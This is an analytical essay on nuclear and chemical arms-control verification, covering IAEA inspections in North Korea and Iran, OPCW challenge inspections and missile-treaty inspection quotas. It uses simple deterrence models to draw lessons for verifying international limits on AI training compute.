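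A simplified example shows how much that matters. Suppose inspectors make two visits a year and the critical time is three months. If the visits are always in January and July, the state can start just after one of them and finish before the next, so the detection probability is zero. If the visits are six months apart on secret dates, and the state has to choose its starting date in advance, the probability is 0.5. But a state that can wait and watch will start when the inspectors leave, and the probability drops to zero again. The inspectors could instead draw lots each month, with a one-in-six chance of a visit. They would still make two visits a year on average, and the chance of at least one in the next three months would be

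1 − (5/6)^3 ≈ 0.42

whenever the state started. Waiting would gain it nothing. With a critical time of one month, however, the probability would be only 0.17, and the inspectors would need more visits. The IAEA now carries out some inspections at short notice on random dates, an approach that it developed for plants that make reactor fuel.

### North Korea's mismatched plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. It then declared a reactor and a nearly finished plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, both at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. It also showed the inspectors some plutonium, all of which it claimed to have extracted in a single operation in 1990. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) puts the amount at less than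 100 grams.

The inspectors sampled the plutonium and liquid waste from the plant. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long its fuel spent in the reactor, and the waste from the same fuel should match. By July 1992 it was clear that the samples didn't. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the Security Council that the IAEA (1993) published. The waste implied that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, and the plutonium implied that there was more waste somewhere. The analysis also suggested several extractions, not one, but it couldn't show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

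To find out, the inspectors needed the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 North Korea had let IAEA officials briefly visit two places where the agency suspected the waste was stored. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency stopped pursuing it, so a short visit was enough to resolve a false alarm. The other looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside.

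Satellite photographs, which Fischer writes came from the United States, showed that the building had been constructed with a lower storey that landscaping now hid. They also showed another location in Nyongbyon, laid out like a waste store, where people were covering the ground with earth, removing the road and planting trees.

The agency first asked for an informal visit, which it thought would be less dramatic than a formal demand. When that failed, on 9 February 1993 Blix requested a "special inspection" of both waste sites. The agreements already allowed inspections beyond the routine ones, but the IAEA had never used this power at an undeclared site. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party.

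Blix took the photographs to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states. A participant recalls in an oral history published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that the photographs persuaded the board to support the request. The board backed it on 25 February without a vote and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the treaty, which requires three months' notice. The IAEA offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets during an inspection, a form of managed access, but North Korea still refused. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

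### What detection achieved without access

The Security Council responded on 11 May by inviting North Korea to meet its obligations. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but didn't open the two sites. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer use the fuel to reconstruct the reactor's history, and so lost another way to estimate the missing plutonium. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea warned that sanctions would mean war.

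A visit by former president Jimmy Carter reopened talks, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium programme under inspection in return for two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion, fuel oil and steps towards diplomatic relations. Inspectors would have to wait to visit the waste sites until much of the reactor project was finished, which Fischer estimates would take five to seven years or more.

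Detection therefore led to a freeze, which mattered because one of the unfinished North Korean reactors could have produced 40–50 kg of plutonium a year, five or six significant quantities. But the freeze did not establish how much plutonium North Korea already had. Fischer concludes that Washington decided it could live with that uncertainty if North Korea produced no more. Critics replied that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have started, and that others would copy it. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, which favours the critics, at least on whether the bargain lasted.

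The board had based its finding of a breach on the refusal of access, without having to prove that any plutonium was missing. This closes an obvious loophole, but it gives a guilty state a choice of penalties. Let R be what the state loses by refusing inspectors, compared with complying and after counting whatever it keeps. If R is smaller than L, the penalty for a proven violation, the state will refuse, and the deterrence threshold becomes

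p ≥ G / (G + R)

where p is now the chance that an inspection request comes at all. If L is nine times the gain G, a threshold of 0.1 looks sufficient. If refusing costs only a quarter of G, the threshold is 0.8. If a state can refuse and bargain its way to a better position than compliance would have given it, R is negative and no chance of being found out will deter it.

Lack of access can also prevent inspectors from disproving a false alarm. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and didn't return until November 2002. Baute writes that while they were away, satellite images were far from sufficient to show whether nuclear work was going on, nobody could verify defectors' stories, and people took the most pessimistic readings at face value. By 7 March 2003, the inspectors had made 247 inspections at 147 sites without finding evidence of a revived programme. They wanted more time, but the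 American-led invasion began that month. The occupying powers later conducted their own search and found nothing to contradict the inspectors' findings.

### The Additional Protocol and its limits

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA to begin redesigning its inspections in 1993. In May 1997 its board adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, ore-processing plants and some materials the older rules left out. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the routine inspection points, which at Tuwaitha would have let them ask to see the building next door. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

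Inspectors can also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory then checks the cloths for uranium and plutonium, sometimes in single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The isotopes in a particle can show that somebody handled enriched uranium at the site, even after the equipment is gone. Baute credits such samples with helping to uncover Iraq's programme and calls them one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

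He also argues that inspectors with this authority in 1991 would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already on the site, but less convincing for Tarmiya, where they would first have needed a reason to go. Iraq would also have had to accept the protocol, which is voluntary. According to an IAEA text from about 2021, the protocol was in force in 136 states, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are among the hardest cases, have narrower agreements. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's findings for 2024 covered only the items under safeguards in those three states.

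If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work in a state with the protocol in force, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities and that the system with the protocol has had no known major failure. That record is encouraging, but it would not include a programme that nobody has discovered. Inspectors also still depend on the host to grant access, as the dispute over Iran's undeclared sites later showed.

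Money is another limit. According to the IAEA text from about 2021, funding for safeguards has not kept pace with demand, so the agency has to decide which states to inspect most closely. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) models how an inspectorate could divide its effort among many states so as to deter them all. In a simple version based on the plutonium store, three states each have 200 cans and would need to empty ten, but they would gain different amounts from a bomb, so deterring them takes detection probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Inspectors can deter all three with 42, 14 and five measurements, or 61 in total. If they instead make about 20 measurements in each state, the detection probability is 0.65 everywhere, which is higher than necessary for two of the states but too low to deter the one with the most to gain.

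The uneven division works only if the inspectorate knows what each state would gain, and an international agency can hardly publish a ranking of its members by how much they want nuclear weapons. The IAEA's rules from the late 1980s and early 1990s avoided the need for one by setting the same standards for each type of facility in every country. The agency now designs a separate plan for each state, based on the technical routes that state could use to obtain material for a bomb, and deliberately does not judge the state's intentions in that analysis. If the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion about a state, it can reduce its checks at some declared facilities under what it calls integrated safeguards. These applied to 69 states at the end of 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

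## Challenge inspections in the chemical and missile treaties

States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a month before the IAEA asked to enter North Korea's two undeclared sites. The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and its right of entry is much more explicit than the IAEA's. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member must let the inspectors in. The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, none of which appears ever to have demanded a challenge inspection.

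### How a challenge inspection works

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a government sends its request for a challenge inspection to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. The request goes to both the director-general and the 41-member Executive Council. An annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, requires the government to name the state it suspects and the point of entry, describe the size and type of the site, identify the rules at issue and supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the OPCW notifies the host. The treaty sets no standard of proof, although it requires members to avoid unfounded requests.

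The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority of all its members. The Council can do this only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop at which 28 experts worked through a fictional inspection. Blocking an inspection takes 31 of 41 votes, so a member that stays away in effect votes for the inspection. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the council must agree by consensus before an inspection can begin.

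After that, the treaty's deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. For an undeclared site, they are:

| Hours after arrival | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
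| 36 | The host brings the inspectors to the site |
| 108 | The host lets the inspectors inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The last figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a US government guide for industry, and allows for the maximum of 84 hours inside.

Most of the possible delay comes from arguments over the site's perimeter. The accuser must draw it at least ten metres outside any building, without cutting through a security fence. The host may propose a larger perimeter that contains all of the first. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's version stands. Those 72 hours, plus 36 for the journey, make up the 108-hour deadline. Tucker's experts pointed out that a host might want a larger perimeter to dilute the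 search. At a declared chemical plant, the two sides have less to argue about, and the inspection can start within about 27 hours.

Including the 12 hours' notice, a host that uses every permitted delay can take five days to open a site after learning that it is under suspicion. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the lowest limit proposed for training runs.

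While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits, search departing lorries and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre band around the perimeter. They can't search people or their personal cars. Before the inspectors arrive, the host keeps its own record of vehicles leaving. According to Tucker, the OPCW thought this procedure had no credibility.

### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host must give as much access as it can, but it may protect military and commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty allows it, for example, to remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers, limit sample tests to whether listed chemicals are present, or have inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means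 that what it withheld is unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Britain tried this out at its own government sites. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told Tucker's workshop that no building had proved too sensitive to allow inspectors at least some access.

The protections weaken the evidence. Software on the inspectors' chemical analyser can "blind" the results at five levels, the strictest of which gives only a yes or a no. At that level, an analyst can't tell whether the match is exact, or even whether the machine is working. The software also ignores substances not on the treaty's lists, so a sample that might contain a new agent has to go to an outside laboratory. The OPCW's staff estimated that they could collect and analyse at most seven samples on site during an inspection.

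An agreement on training runs could not copy the treaty's list unchanged, because logging off computers would hide much of what inspectors came to see.

### Why nobody has asked

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use (the treaty's procedure for suspected attacks) since 1997. There is no sign of a request since that update. In a November 2026 speech, published as the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. It asked the OPCW to identify those responsible but did not call for a challenge inspection.

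Governments have publicly accused other states of violating the convention without requesting an inspection, so embarrassment at making the accusation does not explain why they held back. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites within a week. A law-journal note, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead.

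An inspection carries a risk that a speech does not, which is that the inspectors may find nothing. Tucker thought them unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies. Suppose the accuser believes they have a chance v of proving a violation. It gains B if they do and loses C if they don't. A request pays when vB ≥ (1 − v)C, or

v ≥ C / (B + C)

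A government might be 80% sure that a factory is making nerve agent, but give inspectors only a 50% chance of proving it after a five-day delay and under managed access. Then v, the probability that an inspection finds proof, is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If an inspection that finds no proof would hurt the accuser as much as a successful one would help, the government should request one only if v is at least 0.5, so it makes no request. Anything that makes proof harder therefore lowers the probability of detection in two ways, by making inspections less likely to succeed and governments less likely to request them.

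Besides these political consequences, the accuser may face a financial penalty under the treaty. After each inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay part of the cost.

Protecting intelligence sources is another plausible reason. In Tucker's fictional case, the American evidence consists of infrared images, an intercepted telephone call, and a remark that a chemical worker made to a visiting doctor. Disclosing all of it could endanger the worker and alert the plant's managers that somebody was listening to their calls. The treaty allows some secrecy, since it asks only for "appropriate" information and the accuser's observer can brief the inspectors confidentially. But secrecy can't explain every case, since Britain's November speech publicly named the poison that Britain believes killed the Russian opposition leader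 Alexei Navalny in 2024.

Tucker also mentions the fear of a retaliatory inspection. Governments have at least retaliated with demands short of an inspection. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reported that in September 2020, a month after an earlier poisoning of Navalny, Russia used the treaty's consultation rules to demand Germany's test results and samples within ten days. A country with a large chemical industry has more to lose from a retaliatory inspection than one with little to protect.

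Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer a further explanation in a Uppsala University blog post, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They write that states do not invoke challenge inspections when a great power is the violator's patron. The chemical record can't confirm this, because violators without a patron have not faced a challenge inspection either. A patron would also struggle to find the 31 Council votes needed to stop an inspection. It could do more to protect the violator afterwards, since the Council needs a two-thirds majority to act on the findings and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions. That protection reduces the penalty L more than the detection probability, and it gives an accuser less to gain from proof.

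Easier alternatives explain more of members' reluctance to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention urges members to consult first, and a state that receives a question must answer within ten days. A member can also put its question through the Executive Council, ask for a group of experts to examine the answer, and call for a special session if it is still dissatisfied. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain used this route with Russia. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that Russia replied eight days later and that France wrote again in May.

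However, an answer may not resolve the concern. In March the European Union (2026) complained that Russia had still given no plausible explanation for the use of riot-control agents in Ukraine. The FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line, wanted members to move on to a formal OPCW investigation.

Members have also asked the OPCW for help on their own territory. Its staff have worked in Britain, Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere after the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. The inviting government wants them there and can hand over victims' blood or contaminated soil. These invitations largely explain why members have managed without challenge inspections. A limit on AI training could not count on similar invitations, because a covert training run leaves no victims whose government could invite inspectors in.

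### Whether an unused right deters

Some officials and analysts worried as early as 2002 that challenge inspections would lose their deterrent effect unless a state soon requested one. No state has. The many accusations of cheating since 1997 make it hard to believe that this is because the inspections deter all cheating, though that is possible in principle.

A violator can still draw conclusions from the record. Suppose members have had serious suspicions about one another ten times, which is an invented figure. If each suspicion had a one-in-four chance of leading to a request, all ten would pass without one only about 6% of the time. A violator could reasonably assume that the chance is lower still. Take the four-step example from the first section and reduce the chance of a request from 0.8 to 0.25:

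p = 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.13

To deter cheating, the penalty must now be about seven times the gain, up from one and a half times. The right to request a challenge inspection still deters some cheating, because a violator can't be sure that the next accuser will refrain from using it as earlier ones did. It may also help explain why Russia answers questions at all.

The value of a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty depends on whether the OPCW could act on a request. In its 2025 update, the OPCW reported that 51 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies. Lack of money has become a more serious problem. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), in November 2026 members had still not paid about a quarter of that year's budget, and the director-general asked all departments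 to pause operational work from December.

### Anywhere, any time, until it applied at home

The United States had once wanted much broader inspection rights. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft ban on chemical weapons that included challenge inspections, before American and Soviet inspectors had carried out even a routine inspection on each other's soil. Washington then sought inspections anywhere and at any time for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which was to eliminate a class of American and Soviet missiles. The United States withdrew the proposal in the summer of 1987, once Moscow seemed willing to agree. American officials had begun to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at intelligence sites and in private factories.

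The treaty the two sides signed that December limited inspections to sites on an agreed list. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Each could also station inspectors outside one of the other's factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty Americans lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The narrower rights were easier to accept because the treaty banned the missiles outright, so a satellite photograph of a single missile would have exposed a violation.

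START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed suspect-site inspections only to check that neither side was secretly assembling missiles for mobile launchers. Inspectors could visit only named factories, and their visits counted towards an annual quota of 15 that also covered ordinary data inspections. If a side suspected any other place, it could request a visit through the treaty's joint commission, but the other side could refuse. It is unclear how often either side used its right to suspect-site inspections.

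A quota of inspections at listed sites avoids most of the problems that have kept challenge inspections from happening. Inspectors don't have to give a reason for coming, so they accuse nobody and reveal no sources, and if they find nothing, nobody loses face. But the quota only works if the list includes the right places. Large missiles need specialised factories, which both sides mostly knew about. A list of known data centres would address part of the problem of covert training runs, but it would miss any data centre the other parties didn't know about.

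### Letting the data make the accusation

The Uppsala proposal is meant to allow inspections as far-reaching as challenge inspections without requiring anyone to make an accusation. It came out of a two-day event in April 2026, at which about 60 people worked with records of past arms-control agreements. Using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties with many members rely on permanent institutions for inspections about ten times as often as treaties between two states do, and that those institutions make much more use of remote monitoring.

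They therefore suggest a new organisation with a Global AI Monitoring Network. It would track electricity-grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use, and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others when a state asked or the data looked odd. An anomaly in the computing data would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that verification would never depend on one government's willingness to accuse another. Nobody would then bear the cost C in the accuser's condition above.

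The paper leaves open how sensitive the automatic triggers should be, but they can produce many false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 large computing sites, two of which are hiding covert training runs, and an annual screening flags 90% of violators and 2% of innocent sites. It would raise about 1.8 true alarms and 20 false ones, so only about one inspection in 12 would be at a guilty site. If each inspection took eight days, one team might just cope. But a run can finish in days or weeks, so annual screening would miss most of them. Monthly screening with the same error rate would produce about 240 false alarms a year, enough to occupy more than five teams full-time. If each team needed 30 inspectors, as in Tucker's fictional inspection, five teams would require 150, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's entire inspectorate at about 100.

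Needless inspections would also burden innocent hosts. A country with 100 of these sites would face about 24 a year, and each might expose commercial or military secrets. Under Avenhaus's version of the deterrence condition, that burden raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating.

Such an inspection would carry less stigma than one demanded by a rival government, so each false alarm would do less harm. The organisation could also send a written question first and inspect only if the answer was unconvincing. That would spare most innocent sites an inspection, but with the chemical treaty's ten-day limit for replies, it would give a guilty site ten more days before inspectors arrived.

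## Iran: delayed access and the traces a site keeps

Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and accepted IAEA inspections four years later. Since 2002, inspectors have asked to enter a series of undeclared sites. They eventually got into most of them, but often only after Iran had demolished buildings or scraped away the soil. Iran has also suffered much heavier penalties than North Korea did in the 1990s, including two rounds of UN sanctions and two bombing campaigns.

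### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, told a press conference that Iran had built nuclear facilities without informing the IAEA. One was at Natanz, where Iran would enrich uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026), some of the group's information proved accurate, and the United States already knew about at least some of the work. Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003.

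Building an enrichment plant in secret did not necessarily break the rules at the time, because a state normally had to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to tell the IAEA as soon as it decided to build. In March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old rule, although its safeguards agreement did not allow it to make that change alone.

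Iran relied on that announcement to defend its secrecy about a second enrichment plant, Fordow, which it revealed to the IAEA in September 2009. Days later, the American, British and French leaders said their intelligence services had already found it. It is unclear when Iran decided to build Fordow, because Iran never gave the IAEA all the information it wanted about the decision. If Iran decided before March 2007, keeping the plant secret would have broken the stricter rule even on Iran's own argument.

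### Parchin: 43 months from request to access

In November 2011 the IAEA published evidence that Iran had worked on designing a nuclear bomb. Some of it concerned a large cylinder that Iran had reportedly installed in 2000 at the Parchin military complex. The IAEA had information that the cylinder was a chamber built to contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosive. Engineers could use such a chamber to test whether explosives would squeeze a dummy bomb core evenly.

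The IAEA asked for access in February 2012. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) describes what satellite images showed afterward. Iran appeared to shroud the main building, rework its outer walls and replace part of the roof, while large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

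The IAEA gained access in September 2015. Even then, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, Iranians took the samples under the direction of inspectors who were not physically present. The IAEA said it had nevertheless made sure the samples were authentic. Yukiya Amano, its director general, then visited the building and saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber.

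The samples weakened Iran's account of the building but did not prove the IAEA's. Iran claimed that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few for the IAEA to conclude that anybody had used nuclear material there. FDD (2017) interpreted the particles as a sign of undeclared uranium. Kelley (2016), however, questioned the allegation about the chamber itself in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* An inspection in early 2012 might have settled the argument if the cylinder was still there, but the IAEA had information that the building had gone out of use in late 2003.

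The IAEA concluded that Iran had coordinated weapons-related work until the end of 2003, and that Iran's activities at Parchin since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification. Its board nonetheless closed the investigation in December 2015. A month later the UN lifted its sanctions under a new nuclear deal, so Iran faced little penalty for its obstruction at Parchin.

### Uranium particles at cleaned-up sites

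In 2019 the IAEA began asking about undeclared nuclear work that it eventually traced to four other places. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) sets out what happened at each:

| Site | Clean-up | Access | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad, a warehouse in Tehran | Scraped from November 2018 | February 2019 | Uranium particles, some of them enriched |
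| Varamin, a pilot plant for processing uranium | Mostly demolished in 2004 | Refused in January 2020, allowed after August | Uranium particles |
| "Marivan", an explosives test area | Buildings demolished from July 2019 | Refused in January 2020, allowed after August | Uranium particles |
| Lavisan-Shian, where Iran had drilled uranium metal | Levelled before the IAEA could visit | Not sought, because the agency saw no value in it | None |

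Iran let inspectors into Turquzabad within weeks of their first questions, but by then it had had months to clean up. Satellite images cited by FDD (2019) show Iran emptying containers there in the summer of 2018, before Israel's prime minister publicly identified the warehouse that September. The inspectors still found uranium particles. They also found particles at Varamin, some 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings there.

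The uranium particles at Turquzabad suggested that somebody had converted uranium from one chemical form to another, and they supported other evidence that containers from Varamin had ended up there. Some of the enriched particles resembled contamination that inspectors had traced to imported centrifuge parts.

But samples cannot show how much uranium a site once held or where it went. FDD also points out that a sample reveals only what was at the exact spot it came from. The host can always offer an innocent explanation. Iran suggested, without offering evidence, that saboteurs had contaminated Varamin. For Marivan, it blamed a mine and laboratory run by another country. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the agency called that explanation "possible" in 2023 and closed its questions, although it still assessed that Iran had carried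 out explosive experiments at Marivan.

Sampling one site can also alert the host to clean up another. The demolition at Marivan began immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Lavisan-Shian shows that other evidence can sometimes replace samples. The IAEA had indications, including photographs, that Iran had worked on uranium metal at an unidentified location in 2003, and further analysis led it to the site. It concluded that Iran had drilled at least one of ten uranium metal discs, which together weighed about 10 kg.

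### The argument over 24 days

The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers set a deadline for resolving disputes like the one over Parchin. The Additional Protocol, which Iran agreed to apply again, set no such deadline. HuffPost's *Is Iran's Nuclear Program Really Getting a 24-Day Pass?* explains that Iran and the IAEA had 14 days after an access request to settle the matter. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

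The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia and China. Five votes were enough for a decision, so the Western members could overrule Iran even if Russia and China sided with Iran. However, as the Israeli research institute INSS noted, only the IAEA could start the process. A government that suspected a site therefore had to persuade the agency first.

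Critics thought the deadline was far too long. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, contrasted it with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that experts from both American parties had urged. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* reported that the 24 days would begin only after an exchange of questions with no time limit, and that further appeals could follow. Critics argued that Iran could use that time to remove small-scale work and clean the room. Defenders replied that nuclear material leaves traces that outlast a clean-up. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, added that no other international agreement gave the IAEA a comparable way to force access.

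The defenders were largely right about uranium. Inspectors found uranium particles at all three of the later sites they sampled, after delays much longer than 24 days. This is strong evidence that removing equipment and demolishing buildings doesn't reliably remove the traces. It isn't a fair test of every possible clean-up, because the inspectors had specific reasons to visit those sites and would have struggled to learn of a site that Iran had cleaned perfectly.

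The critics had a better case about work that needs no uranium, because an explosives test can use a substitute metal and the equipment can be driven away. Computer modelling is even harder to establish by sampling. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers as late as 2009. Swabs could not have confirmed this, and the agency relied on information from other governments and on Iranian publications. The evidence left by a stopped training run is likewise in hardware and records rather than in dust.

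The deadline seems never to have been tested. The IAEA requested access to Varamin and Marivan under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, and Iran refused for seven months. By then the United States had left the deal, so the Western members had only four of the five votes needed.

The value of lasting traces can be added to the four-step calculation from the first section. Let t be the chance that inspectors arrive before a clean-up, v the chance that they then prove the violation, and w the chance that they prove it after a clean-up. Together, access and proof contribute

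tv + (1 − t)w

Suppose delays cut t to 0.2 and v is 0.8. If inspectors can prove nothing from a cleaned site, w is 0 and the expression equals 0.16. With the earlier chances of 0.7 for noticing the site and 0.8 for requesting an inspection, the detection probability is about 0.09, and the penalty must be about ten times the gain to deter cheating. If traces raise w to 0.5, the expression equals 0.56, the detection probability rises to about 0.31, and the penalty needs to be only a little over twice the gain.

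Late proof can support a penalty but may not stop the violator from using what it made. The inspectors confirmed uranium at Varamin 17 years after the plant stopped work. Even in 24 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents at half speed could complete a training run of about 10^25 FLOP.

### Penalties that came late, or came anyway

The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the next February, three and a half years after the exiles' press conference. The council passed six resolutions by 2010, four of which imposed restrictions. Iran got these lifted in 2016 by accepting the deal's limits.

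In May 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the deal and reimpose its own sanctions. Official reports indicated that Iran kept to its terms until July 2019, though it had still not declared the old material whose traces inspectors would soon find. Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits.

Sanctions that a state expects to suffer whatever it does cannot deter it from cheating. Let h be the chance that the state suffers the full penalty even if nobody catches it cheating. Getting caught then costs it only (1 − h)L more than it could expect to lose anyway, and the deterrence threshold becomes

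p ≥ G / (G + (1 − h)L)

If L is nine times G, the threshold is 0.1 when h is 0, 0.18 when h is 0.5 and 0.53 when h is 0.9. The American withdrawal gave Iran good reason to think h was well above zero.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. As with North Korea, the finding rested on a failure to cooperate. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks hit declared plants that the IAEA had been inspecting, including Natanz and Fordow. Although the timing makes the attacks look like a penalty for the breach, another government might conclude that declaring a plant exposes it to attack, which would make secrecy more attractive.

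UN sanctions returned that September through a mechanism called snapback. Once a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August. No resolution passed, and the sanctions were back by 28 September. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful, but Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it.

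The ordinary route took longer and has produced less. The board delayed reporting its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, partly to give Iran time to change course, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It reported the finding on 9 September 2026, by a vote of 23 to three with eight abstentions. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) says China and Russia are unlikely to support new penalties.

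### What inspectors lost after the bombing

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and had verified all but 8 kg. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's significant quantities, though it would need further enrichment to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90%. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, the IAEA could give no information on the stock's current size or location.

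The bombing was only one cause of that loss. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, and inspectors had some access until late in the year. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution criticizing it, and blamed the European governments that had triggered the snapback of sanctions. The sanctions for Iran's violations therefore also gave it a reason, or an excuse, to keep out inspectors who might have found new ones.

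In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in September that the continuing war made other inspections impossible in any case. Iran has told the agency that conditions will allow inspections once the war ends.

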